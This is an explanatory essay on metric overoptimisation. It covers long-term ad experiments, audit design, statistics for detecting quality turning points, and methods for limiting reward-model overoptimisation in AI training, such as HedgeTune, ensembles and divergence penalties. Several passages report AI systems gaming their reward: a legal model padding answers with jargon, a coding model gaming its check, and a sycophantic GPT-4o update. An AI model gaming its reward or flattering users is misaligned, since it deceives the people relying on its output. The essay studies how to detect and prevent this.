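In 2019, Ben Gomes, then Google's head of search, wrote that the company could easily increase queries in the short term in "user negative ways", such as turning off spell correction, according to Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google search head worried his team was too involved with ads*. He later testified that he didn't think Google would really do this. Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs Explain Why Search Is Worse* reports that he and the head of advertising agreed to count "groups of queries" instead, which would presumably give less credit when someone had to search twice for the same thing.

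### Google's experiments on advertising load

Showing more advertisements next to search results can raise revenue immediately, but people may learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning. Simply comparing revenue over several months didn't work, because the immediate effect of the extra advertisements was much larger than the slow change in people's habits and varied with the seasons and other changes to the site.

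One group saw, for example, more advertisements than usual for about three months, while the other saw the usual number. Both groups then saw the usual number, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked came from what they had seen before. The experiment also started with a period in which both groups saw the same thing, to check that they were alike.

Suppose extra advertisements raise revenue by 8% in the first week. Three months later, when both groups see the usual number of advertisements again, the group that had seen more clicks 10% less often than the other. If the extra advertisements had stayed, revenue would have been about 1.08 × 0.90 = 0.97 of its old level, a loss of 3% instead of the 8% gain measured by the ordinary test.

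This design gives a result only after the experiment ends. To follow the change as it happened, Google also showed the extra advertisements to a new random set of browsers each day. These users saw the same pages as the long-term group that day but had almost no earlier experience of them. For ten changes to the system, the gap between the two groups shifted quickly at first and then levelled off.

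Comparing people's later willingness to click under identical conditions exposed the problem. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the source for this account, found that this willingness depended on the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked on. Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business. Willingness to click only partly measures quality, because someone can ignore every advertisement and be delighted with the search results, or stop using Google altogether.

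Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, measured how advertising affected use of Pandora, a music service that plays advertisements between songs. They divided almost 35 million listeners into nine groups for 21 months, with more than twice as many advertisements in the highest group as in the lowest. More advertisements led people to listen for fewer hours and on fewer days, and made them less likely to still be listening by the last month. The effect was three times as large as a month-long experiment would have shown.

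Few organisations can wait 21 months for each decision. Google used its long-term studies to build a formula that predicts later behaviour from things it can measure immediately. It had few studies to learn from, and several had tested similar changes. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that if the formula is built using one study and checked against a study of nearly the same change, it will look more accurate than it is.

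### Starting before the optimisation

A metric's owner should measure quality independently before anyone starts trying to raise the metric, because the real gains often come early, as they did in the first year of payments to family doctors in Britain. An audit that began in the second year would have found almost no further improvement, and the metric's owner might have concluded that the payments had never worked.

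Taking readings early also makes it possible to find faults in the measure itself before an important decision depends on it. Kohavi and colleagues recommend constantly running comparisons in which both groups get the same thing. With the usual statistical threshold, about 5% of these should show a difference by chance. If many more do, there is a problem with the measurement.

The email company can store a random sample of old emails and replies, along with a working copy of the original system, and have experts rate them later, when it can afford to. But it can't find out later whether last year's customers would have stayed if they had used a different system. For this it needs to keep some customers on the old version. According to *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Facebook withholds all of its experimental changes from such a group to measure their combined long-term effect.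 The people in the group miss any real improvements, so a hospital would find this harder to justify than a website.

The baseline group should also be free of effects from earlier tests. After one 47-day Microsoft experiment ended, its effects on users took about three weeks to disappear. Anyone who reused the same groups during those weeks would have measured some of the old experiment's effect along with the new one's.

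### When the audit becomes a target

One objection is that the independent measure is also a metric. If decisions depend on it, people will work to raise it, and it will fail in the same ways as the first one.

Google's use of raters is an example of how this can happen without dishonesty. The company says that raters' scores don't directly affect ranking, and that no single rating changes a page's position. But its overview of the process also says that ratings provide positive and negative examples for improving its systems. The Department of Justice's slides list several parts of the ranking system that Google trained or adjusted on rating data, including RankBrain and DeepRank. According to notes the department released of a call with a Google engineer, Google sets most of its ranking signals by fitting them to data that include raters' labels.

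Both accounts can be true, because a single rating doesn't change the ranking of the page it describes, but many ratings together train the system to favor what raters like. If raters overrate long, authoritative-sounding pages, the system may learn to rank such pages higher, and the raters will then approve of its results. Raters can still catch many faults, but they will miss those that come from biases they share with the system.

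Site owners can also optimize for the raters, because Google publishes the full guidelines. Zyppy's *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard*, for example, bases its advice to site owners on the raters' criteria. Some who follow such advice will hire people who know the subject, and others will only add an impressive biography.

Even a sensible measure of later behaviour can become a target. Kohavi, Tang and Xu write in a later book that Bing now weighs revenue against sessions per user and other signs of user experience when it judges a change. This protects against the mistake in the earlier experiment, but Bing's engineers are now trying to raise sessions per user too, and they could in principle do so with notifications that bring people back for no good reason. Google's formula for predicting later behaviour has the same problem, and only new long-term studies can show whether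 it still works.

The owner can slow this decay by using the audit sparingly. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a program that all answer 80% of questions correctly, and audits each on the same 1,000 held-out questions. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best one will score about 83% by luck alone. A developer who instead picks a version by the metric and audits only that one will get 80% on average, which is its true accuracy. The owner can protect the audit further by telling the engineers only whether the version passed, not which questions it got wrong.

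A pass mark can also become less reliable if people can keep retrying. If a bad version has a 10% chance of passing by luck, a team that submits ten of them has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The owner should limit the number of attempts or use new questions each time.

Replacing the questions regularly also makes old leaks less useful. The owner needs to run the old and new sets together at least once, or nobody can tell whether a lower score comes from worse work or harder questions. The owner can change raters and methods in the same way, such as by using expert ratings one quarter and calls to customers the next.

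Secrecy helps, but teachers or doctors who don't know the criteria they are judged by can't correct an unfair one. One compromise is to publish the criteria, as Google does, and keep secret which cases the raters will see. This makes it harder to prepare special cases for the audit, though people can still learn what raters tend to like.

None of these precautions removes the problem, because an audit is only worth paying for if it affects decisions. Over time, the projects that pass will get more money and the people who run them will get promoted, even if nobody has made the audit a target. The audit's decay can be slow, and after ten years of competition on ImageNet, programs still ranked in nearly the same order on new photographs as on the original ones. But an owner who wants to know how far the decay has gone needs another measure, probably slower and more expensive, such as meeting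 fifty customers to go through what happened to each of them. That measure will have faults too, and it may miss the same thing as the others if nobody has thought to look for it.

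## Finding the turning point in paired measurements

Once the email company has an independent measure, it can record two numbers after every round of changes to its system. The metric is customers' average rating of the replies, and quality is the share of a random sample of replies that experts judge to be good. To find the turning point, the company should check whether the latest rise in the metric came with a rise in quality.

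In the invented figures below, the metric rises by 1 in every round and the experts audit 400 replies each time.

| Round | Metric | Good replies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | |
| 2 | 2 | 56% | +6 |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | +5 |
| 4 | 4 | 64% | +3 |
| 5 | 5 | 65% | +1 |
| 6 | 6 | 64% | −1 |
| 7 | 7 | 61% | −3 |
| 8 | 8 | 57% | −4 |

Quality peaks at round 5 but is still 7 points higher at round 8 than at the start. Its correlation with the metric over all eight rounds is +0.48, so the metric still looks moderately useful. Over the last four rounds, the correlation is −0.97. The replies seem to get worse each time the metric rises in those later rounds, but this doesn't show in the overall correlation because it includes the early gains.

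### How long it takes to confirm a fall

Audits of 400 replies aren't precise enough to show the fall straight away. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of good replies in two audits, the difference between them has a standard error of

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/400 + p₂(1 − p₂)/400 )

The standard error of the difference between rounds 5 and 7 is 3.4 points, so the fall from 65% to 61% is only about 1.2 standard errors. By convention, a difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. The fall from 65% to 57% in round 8 is about 2.3 standard errors, so the company can't confirm the peak at round 5 until then. If it sends 10,000 replies a round, keeping the round 5 version would have produced about 1,300 more good replies by the end of round 8.

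The changes from one round to the next are even harder to interpret. None of the seven is statistically significant by itself, including the initial 6-point rise. A manager who stopped at the first audit to show a fall would have stopped in the right place here, but partly by luck, because a real rise of 3 points, like the one between rounds 3 and 4, would look like a fall about one time in five.

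Larger audits reduce the delay. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 61%, the company needs to audit about 2,280 replies a round, which takes 190 hours at five minutes each. With 400 replies, the chance is about 21%. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point fall would require about 9,000 replies a round.

The comparison needs fewer emails if the old and new versions answer the same ones. Suppose the new version turns 7% of the replies from good to bad and 3% from bad to good. Quality still falls by 4 points, but because both versions answer equally difficult emails, about 480 are enough to detect the drop. *Better Call Reward*, the study of legal questions mentioned earlier, compared a model's answers to the same 320 test questions before and after training. After training, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

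### False alarms from choosing the best round

The company chose round 5 because it had the highest audit result, but the highest result in a series is usually partly luck. Suppose true quality is 65% in all eight rounds. The best of the first seven audits will be about 3 points too high on average. Comparing round 8 with that audit will produce a false alarm more than 10% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single comparison planned in advance. If the company compares every new round with the best earlier one, the chance of at least one false alarm is more than one in four.

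The evidence at round 8 is therefore weaker than it looked. A threshold that allows for seven possible comparisons would be about 2.7 standard errors, and the fall of 2.3 is below it. If the company has stored its replies, it can test for the fall again by having experts rate about 580 previously unrated replies from each of rounds 5 and 8. This would give it an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of 8 points, and luck in the earlier audits would not affect the result.

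Fitting a curve through all the audits can give an earlier warning. A quadratic fitted to the first seven is falling by 3.8 points a round at the end, a slope more than two standard errors below zero. But a quadratic can't level off without turning down. If audits 6 and 7 had also found 65%, the fitted curve would still have been falling by 1.8 points a round at the end, although the audits would have shown only a stall. A downturn in the fitted curve is a good reason to run a larger audit, but it can't replace one. Curve fitting also gives no warning of the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found in more capable systems.

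Gui and colleagues count a fall in quality under best-of-n only if it remains after allowing for the many values of n they searched, so that they don't mistake a lucky peak for a turning point. In one test on maths problems, quality peaked at 96 candidates and was 0.8 points lower at 256. They did not count this fall because the uncertainty ranged from a rise of 0.7 to a fall of 2.3. In another test of the same reward model, with the same answers in a different input format, quality peaked at four candidates and then fell by 6 points. The uncertainty ranged from a fall of 3.2 to a fall of 8.8, so they counted it.

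They also tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with up to 32 candidates. Only one of the 65 combinations passed their test for a rise followed by a fall, losing 5.9 points between 2 candidates and 32. Three others lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points and were best with no selection, so a developer who looked only for a peak in the middle would have missed these losses.

Gui and colleagues tested whether this knowledge helps by using half the data to decide whether a combination needed a limit on n, and the other half to measure the gain from the limit. The limits raised the share of correct answers by 0.85 points on average over all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six whose highest-scoring answers were worse than average. Most combinations needed no limit below 32, though more than 32 candidates might still do harm.

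### Finding the best selection strength with HedgeTune

A developer who uses best-of-n can calculate expected quality for many values of n at once from a sample of candidates with both metric and quality scores, instead of waiting for one round after another. Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses such a sample to find the selection strength at which slightly more selection would neither raise nor lower quality.

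It first converts the metric scores to percentiles. If q(u) is the average quality of candidates at percentile u, expected quality with n candidates is the integral of q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. Its slope is zero when

∫ q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The term 1 + n ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. For ten candidates, that percentile is 0.905. A slightly larger n therefore makes winners above the percentile more common and winners below it less common. At the peak, the two groups of winners are equally good on average, so replacing winners from one group with winners from the other gains nothing. HedgeTune finds the n at the peak numerically and rounds it to a whole number.

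Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a case where quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). The best candidates score at about the 92nd percentile, and the highest-scoring ones are nearly worthless. If the best possible candidate is worth 1, the expected quality of the top scorer is 0.19 with one candidate, 0.68 with 12 or 13, and 0.32 with 80. HedgeTune found this peak exactly.

The method relies on the theorem that quality changes direction at most once as n grows. The developer should still check that the slope goes from positive to negative, because the slope is also zero at the bottom of a curve that falls and then rises.

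HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of n candidates with probability proportional to e^(λ × metric). When λ is 0, every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n, which always picks the top scorer. Raising λ a little moves probability towards candidates with higher metric scores. This helps only if the higher scorers are also better among the candidates likely to be selected. At the best λ, the average covariance between metric and quality is zero. The developer calculates the covariance within each batch of n candidates, weighting each candidate by its chance of being selected, and averages over many batches.

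Suppose a single batch has three replies, with metric percentiles of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and quality of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6.

| λ | Chance of selecting each reply | Expected quality | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.53 | positive |
| 3.5 | 5%, 19%, 76% | 0.63 | zero |
| 10 | 0%, 2%, 98% | 0.61 | negative |

Always choosing the top scorer would give 0.60. The softer choice does better because it sometimes picks the middle reply, which is the best.

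### HedgeTune's results and the scores it needs

Khalaf and colleagues tested the idea on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. They made the metric identical to the true score except among the top scorers, where they reversed it. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the best λ gave results about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n, even when they reversed only the top 5%.

They then trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger one, sometimes with 25% of the labels wrong. Where quality under best-of-n rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the same peak and stayed nearly level as the number of candidates grew. In some runs the metric was misleading from the start, and the best λ was 0, which means ignoring the metric. In a few runs, quality fell or stayed flat at first and rose only with many candidates, so a developer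 who tested only the first few values of n would have missed the gain. The true scores in these tests came from a model rather than people.

HedgeTune needs true scores for its sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every answer. The developer has to collect these scores only once, but should probably repeat the process if the metric, the model or the kind of question changes. Soft best-of-n is harder to tune because the theorem about a single turning point doesn't cover it and the usual estimates can become unstable.

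A plain random sample is a poor choice for calibrating strong selection. Of 400 random replies, only about four will be in the top 1% by metric score, but when the highest-scoring of a hundred candidates wins, most winners come from that 1%. The email company should have experts rate extra replies from the top of the range, then give each of these less weight so that the sample still represents all replies.

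In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) calibrated their methods on only 200 multiple-choice science questions and got useful results on 4,041 others, using artificial metrics with known error rates. One method was essentially HedgeTune. When the metric picked the right answer 40% of the time or less, roughly what guessing would achieve, this method gave it no weight and used the language model alone, which was right about 63% of the time. Another method could also give the metric a negative weight. It did better with the worst metrics, because the answers they scored highest were probably wrong. This was an easier problem than calibrating a real reward model on open-ended replies, because each question had at most five possible answers and the metrics' errors were artificial.

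### Rolling correlation and the regret gap

When training changes the model itself, the developer has to track both the metric and quality throughout training. *Better Call Reward* tracked both. Its metric gave points for citations, legal jargon and length. It also recorded a true score, which was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, and had no effect on training.

The *rolling correlation* is the correlation between metric and true score over a recent window, here 128 readings. The *regret gap* is

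(rise in metric since the start) − α × (rise in quality since the start)

Here α is how much the metric rose for each unit of quality gained in an early period, which in this study was the first tenth of training. The gap stays at zero as long as the two keep rising in that proportion.

The table applies both indicators to the email company, using a four-round window for the correlation and the first three rounds to set α.

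| Round | Good replies | Correlation over last four rounds | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | +0.99 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 65% | +0.96 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 64% | +0.75 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 61% | −0.75 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 57% | −0.97 | 5.7 |

The regret gap opens at round 4, while quality is still rising, because it responds to slower gains as well as to losses. That makes it useful as an early warning, but not as evidence that quality has fallen. The rolling correlation changes sign only at round 7 and is very noisy with so few rounds. If quality were constant and the audits varied only by chance, every value between −1 and +1 would be about equally likely, so a correlation of −0.75 or lower would occur about 13% of the time.

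In the legal study, the average metric score rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true score stayed close to zero. By the end, the rolling correlation was −0.020 and the regret gap was 1.097, which means the metric had risen about 1.1 points more than its early relationship with quality could explain. But the correlation stayed near zero for most of training, so it shows no clear moment of decoupling.

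The true score barely reflected a collapse in the share of test questions answered correctly. Before training, about 50% of the answers were right and 40% were wrong, for an average score of 0.10. Afterwards, 7% were right, 4% were wrong and the rest were missing, for an average of about 0.03. Reporting the shares of right, wrong and missing answers separately would have made the collapse obvious.

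The early period was also a poor basis for α. The regret gap depends on the metric and quality rising together during that period, but accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, within the first tenth of the 476 training steps. If quality falls while the metric rises then, α is negative, and any later fall in quality makes the gap smaller.

The study used one model and one training run, and it doesn't settle why the answers disappeared. The model had to put its answer at the end of a response of at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text). Since the metric rewarded length, the model may have reached the limit before giving its answer. *Better Call Reward* suggests testing again with a higher limit.

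*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a low or unstable correlation between reward and real performance as a warning, but cautions that even a high correlation may hold in normal conditions and fail under stress. It recommends looking at the highest-scoring cases directly and testing situations where the metric and the real goal disagree.

### Groups of users the metric misleads

The average can also hide a group that has passed its turning point. Suppose 80% of customers ask simple questions and 20% ask about refunds. A change raises the share of good replies from 60% to 66% for simple questions and lowers it from 60% to 50% for refunds. The overall share rises to 62.8%. An audit of 400 replies would include only about 80 on refunds, too few for a 10-point fall to be statistically significant.

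*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) describes a program that searches past experiments for such groups. For each experiment, it compares the tested change's effect on an early metric with its effect on a long-term outcome. It marks a group as fragile if the early metric moves in one direction within the group while the long-term outcome for all users moves in the other.

Amudala tested it on 80 simulated experiments, 50 from an advertising dataset with almost 14 million records and 30 from a video app with about 7,000 users. For the best early metrics, 13% of group results were fragile in advertising and 68% in video. But the metric and the long-term outcome led to the same overall decision in all 50 advertising experiments and 29 of the 30 video ones.

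That agreement is weak evidence that the metrics were good. The long-term outcome favoured the change in 79 of the 80 experiments, and the best metrics favoured it in all 80, so a manager who approved every change without looking at the data would have matched the long-term outcome just as often. The program also chose the same metrics as correlation alone would have, though it adds a list of groups to watch.

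The definition of a fragile group can mislead someone looking for gaming. The program won't mark refund customers if their ratings rise while their replies get worse, as long as customers overall are better off. It may instead mark a group that the change harmed and whose ratings correctly fell. The email company should compare ratings and audited quality within the same group.

Amudala also doesn't correct for testing many groups. If a change has no effect on a group, random variation will give that group the wrong sign about half the time. So a small group that the program marks once isn't worth much attention, but a large one that it marks in experiment after experiment is worth auditing separately.

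### Other reasons for a bad reading

The link between metric and quality can seem to weaken when nobody is gaming. One cause is that the candidates have become too similar. A school where marks range from 20 to 95 can easily tell its strongest students from its weakest, but if every student scores between 88 and 92, the differences are mostly luck. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. If the metric's correlation with quality is r across the full range, and the spread of metric scores shrinks to a fraction k of what it was, the new correlation is

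r × k / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Suppose quality rises in a straight line with the metric and varies equally around that line everywhere. If the metric's spread then shrinks to a quarter of its original size, a correlation of 0.80 drops to 0.32, but an extra point on the metric still brings as much quality as before.

Range restriction may partly explain why ROUGE, the word-matching metric, agreed with people less often on the better summaries, since good summaries may be harder to tell apart. To check for this, the company can score a fixed set of old replies that includes very bad ones. If the metric still ranks them correctly, it hasn't stopped working altogether. The company can also measure how much quality rises for each extra point on the metric, which range restriction alone doesn't change.

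Measured quality can also reach the top of its scale. If experts already judge 98% of the replies to be good, the metric may keep rising because the replies are getting better in ways that a good-or-bad rating can't show. The company could have experts compare replies side by side or audit only the hardest emails.

A warning indicator can reach its ceiling as well. *Better Call Reward* included a score from 0 to 1 for how much an answer looked like a lawyer's work, regardless of whether it was right. The average score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 during training, and by the end almost every answer had nearly the same score. The score depended mostly on length, which was also what training had increased most. An indicator built from the same features as the metric is likely to reach its limit just when the developer needs it.

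A change in the mix of emails can produce a fall in quality that looks like overoptimisation. Suppose the company's system gives good replies to 70% of easy emails and 45% of hard ones. When 80% of the emails are easy, the overall figure is 65%. If the share of easy emails drops to 48%, the overall figure is 57%. This matches the fall between rounds 5 and 8, even though the system handles each kind of email as well as before. The company can check for this by comparing rounds separately for easy and hard emails, if it recorded which were which.

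### Withdrawing a change at random

Records alone may not show which of these explanations is right, just as bunching before a time limit shows that staff respond to the limit but not whether patients benefit. The company could get better evidence from an experiment at round 8, randomly assigning half its customers to the round 5 version and keeping the rest on the new one. Both groups would then send the same mix of emails in the same weeks, and the same experts could rate the replies without knowing which version produced them.

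If the old version now also gets only 57%, something other than the changes caused the fall, probably a different mix of emails or stricter raters. If it gets 65%, the changes caused it. Looking at the metric and quality results together gives a fuller answer.

| After going back to the old version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Metric falls, quality rises | The changes were gaming and did harm |
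| Metric falls, quality stays the same | Harmless gaming, or quality is at the top of its scale |
| Metric and quality both fall | The changes were improvements, and something else lowered quality |
| Neither moves | The changes had little effect on either |

Range restriction doesn't affect this comparison, because it uses the average quality of each version rather than the correlation between individual scores. The comparison can still miss an improvement if scores are already near the top of the quality scale, so in the second case the company needs a harder audit before it calls the changes gaming. To conclude that quality stayed the same, the company also needs an audit large enough to detect a difference it would care about. Detecting a difference of 8 points again takes about 580 replies from each version.

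If the company made three changes after round 5, it can find out which one did the harm by withdrawing each separately. For each customer, it tosses a coin for each change to decide whether to withdraw it. To judge one change, it compares all the customers who have it with all those who don't. The other two changes are spread evenly between these groups. Every audited reply then provides information about all three changes, though the company would need a larger audit to find out whether they interact.

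The old treatment's effects may persist, as they did after the Microsoft experiment described earlier, so the company should wait before starting the audit. Random withdrawal is also unsuitable where it would take away something people need. When the NHS in England stopped some of its payments to family doctors, it did so for every practice at once. If it had stopped them in a random half of practices, researchers could have compared the same indicator in both halves.

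Some effects can't be undone. A school can bring back the science lessons it cut, but the pupils who went without them will still have missed a year. In cases like this, it is better to introduce the target in a random half of schools first and measure both halves before deciding whether to extend it.

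## Stopping without a quality reading, and repairing the metric

Audit results sometimes arrive too late to be useful. An AI system can go through hundreds of training steps while experts rate one batch of its replies, and a school may wait years to find out how its pupils got on. Whoever is in charge then has to decide when to stop optimizing for the metric, based only on its readings and what they learned about it beforehand.

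### Stopping when the metric's gains slow

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from the geometry described earlier, in which the metric and quality each rise fastest in one direction. The rule needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between those directions. Optimisation should stop before the first step for which

(rise in metric) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (steepest possible rise per unit of distance)

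Distance here means how much the system changes the frequency of each action in each state.

The sine comes from the geometry of a step at an angle φ to the metric's direction. Such a step raises the metric at cos φ times the steepest rate. In the worst case, quality's direction is θ from the metric's direction on the side opposite the step, so the angle between the step and quality's direction is φ + θ. Quality falls if φ + θ is more than 90 degrees, which is equivalent to cos φ being less than sin θ.

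The nail factory from the earlier example illustrates the rule. Its metric, the number of nails, and quality are 45 degrees apart.

| Stage | Metric gained per unit of distance | Quality at the end |
|---|---|---|
| More nails of the same size | 1.00 | 7 |
| Each extra nail costs a little size | 0.89 | 8 |
| Each extra nail costs a lot of size | 0.45 | 6 |

A manager who knows that the angle is 45 degrees uses its sine, 0.71, as the threshold and stops after the second stage, when quality peaks. A cautious manager who allows for 70 degrees uses a threshold of 0.94 and stops at a quality of 7. One who wrongly assumes that the angle is at most 20 degrees uses a threshold of 0.34, never stops, and ends at a quality of 6.

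Anyone using the rule should follow this formula, the paper's Corollary 1, and ignore the pseudocode printed beside it, which reverses the inequality in both the 2023 preprint and the version published in 2024. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would continue only while the metric's gain is at or below the threshold. It would normally stop before its first step, because the gain is steepest at the start.

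Karwowski and colleagues tried the rule in the same simulated worlds where they had counted falls in quality, and it prevented every fall. But it also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the kind of world. In the networks of randomly connected states, the average loss was about 10% but the median was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss. In the worlds with a cliff, the median loss was over 40%.

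The rule gives up a lot of possible improvement because it stops as soon as quality could fall for even one direction within the angle, when quality would still rise for most of them. Without the rule, quality fell in fewer than a fifth of the original experiments. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

The rule also needs a value for θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from how the developer built the metric, or from a sample of expert judgements. The rule therefore still depends on measuring quality, but the developer can do this before optimisation starts, as with HedgeTune. The rule stops sooner than necessary if the estimate is too high, and the result can be as bad as with no rule if it is too low. Distance is also hard to measure, because in a large system the developer can only estimate it from samples,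 which may be slow and noisy.

### Disagreement among reward models

AI developers can also train several reward models and check whether their scores agree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five at a time on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data. They measured quality with a much larger model, as Gao and colleagues did. In some tests they also reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate the disagreement among real raters.

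They combined the five scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose three reward models give one reply 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 10 and 4. The second reply has the higher average, 8 against 7, but the lower minimum, 4 against 7. Its variance is 8, so a penalty of half the variance reduces its average to 4, while the first reply has no variance and stays at 7.

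With best-of-n, Coste and colleagues found no overoptimisation up to 12,500 candidates when they used the lowest score or the variance penalty. Using the plain average led to overoptimisation when some labels were wrong, since one badly mistaken model can still raise the average. In reinforcement learning, the lowest score and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality. Most of the benefit came with four or five reward models.

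Disagreement among the five models also rose during training. With a quarter of the labels wrong, the variance grew about 2.5 times when training used the models' average, but only by about 20% when training penalised variance. A developer can record this variance at every step without consulting an expert. However, Coste and colleagues used disagreement to adjust the score and give no level at which to stop.

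Agreement is weaker evidence. Five models trained on the choices of people who overrate long answers will probably all do the same, and the variance in their scores will stay low while the answers get longer.

### Distance from the starting system

A developer usually knows most about how the metric behaves on the starting system's outputs. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee that weakens as the system moves away from them. If r is the correlation between the metric and quality in the starting system's behaviour, then

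rise in quality ≥ (1/r) × (rise in metric − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both rises are in standard deviations of the starting system's scores. The last term, the *chi-squared divergence*, measures distance as KL divergence does, but gives far more weight to outputs that used to be rare. It is the average of

new probability / old probability − 1

over the new system's outputs.

If r is 0.8 and the metric has risen by 1, a χ² of 1 means that quality has risen by at least 0.5. With a χ² of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so quality may have risen or fallen.

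The guarantee works well in the earlier example of best-of-n with 1% exploits, where the correlation is 0.94. It is largest with seven candidates, which give an expected quality of 0.807, close to the true peak of 0.814. It stays above zero up to 49 candidates, while quality drops below its starting level at 69. But this assumes the developer knows the correlation exactly. A random sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing no exploits. The measured correlation would then be 1, and the formula would set no limit on selection.

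Laidlaw and colleagues also trained programs with a penalty for distance, and compared two ways of measuring it. One is based on the program's choices in each situation, as the usual KL penalty is, and the other on how often each combination of situation and choice occurs. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a program that gives slightly less insulin each time has hardly changed its choices, but the patient's blood sugar may drift far outside the healthy range, which only the second measure detects.

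| True reward (higher is better) | Diabetes (thousands) | Pandemic | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | −72.6 | −12.3 | −2.3 |
| Trained on the metric, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.6 | −57.4 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73.4 | −12.2 | −1.3 |
| χ² penalty on situations and choices | −47.6 | −11.2 | −1.2 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.7 | −0.9 |

Both penalties prevented the disastrous results in the second row. In the diabetes and pandemic simulations, however, the penalty on choices did so by leaving the program about as good as it was at the start. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two ways of measuring distance are equivalent, and the χ² penalty did slightly better than the KL one. These figures are for the penalty strength that worked best in each case, and a developer who can't measure quality wouldn't know which strength that was.

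### When a KL penalty fails

KL divergence has a further weakness if the metric's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a system can then reach an arbitrarily high average metric score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero and quality no better than at the start. It does this by very occasionally producing an extremely overrated output.

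In an invented example, the starting system produces an error larger than t with probability 1/t³. The table shows two ways to raise the average metric score by 10 points.

| Score of the exploit | Old frequency | New frequency | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

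The more extreme exploit has the smaller KL divergence, so a KL penalty penalises it less. If the chance of an error larger than t were e^(−t) instead, the KL divergence would be about 10 in both cases, and the penalty would work. A χ² penalty would discourage both exploits in the table, because the average metric score can't rise by more than √χ² times its original standard deviation. That protection disappears if the errors are so heavy-tailed that they have no finite standard deviation.

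The theorem shows that such systems exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one result on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would score too highly. The best example they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by only 0.026.

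Kwa and colleagues also prove that if quality has no upper limit, and errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, relaxing the KL penalty can raise quality without limit. They doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality, so light tails alone don't show that a reward model is safe. Capping the reward prevents the extreme failure but not ordinary gaming. The coding model described earlier learned to game its check even though it could only pass or fail.

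### Stopping or undoing the latest changes

Once an audit has confirmed a fall, the email company can stop training and go back to the best version it has. This is quick, and OpenAI did it within days when its GPT-4o update proved sycophantic. The company loses any real improvements it made after that version, unless it withdraws the changes separately to find out which ones did harm. If it then resumes training with the same ratings, it will probably end up with the same flattering replies.

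Stopping is harder when people are doing the work. A hospital can't restore its staff's old habits the way a developer can restore a saved copy of an AI system. Ending a reward may also end the good work it paid for, as happened with some of the payments to English family doctors. Gaming may continue after the target is removed, because a teacher who has learned to coach for the exam still knows how to do it.

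### Closing the gap or replacing the metric

If the company knows the exploit, it can change the metric to exclude it, for example by giving no credit to a reply that promises a refund the customer isn't owed. This keeps the rest of the metric and takes little work if a computer can check the rule. But people or programs may find another exploit, as site owners did after each of Google's repairs.

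Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests looking for such gaps before launch by imagining how people would game the metric, but warns against closing them all with detailed rules. For example, a school that counts only teachers' hours in class discourages them from planning lessons. But if it also fixes their hours of planning and discussion, teachers can no longer divide their time in the way that would most help their own pupils.

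Retraining works better for faults that nobody can write down as a rule. The company collects new judgements on the optimised replies, especially the top-scoring ones, and adds them to the reward model's training data. It has to pay for these judgements, and to compare the old and new reward models' scores it has to run both models on the same replies. If the new raters like flattery as much as the old ones did, the fault will remain.

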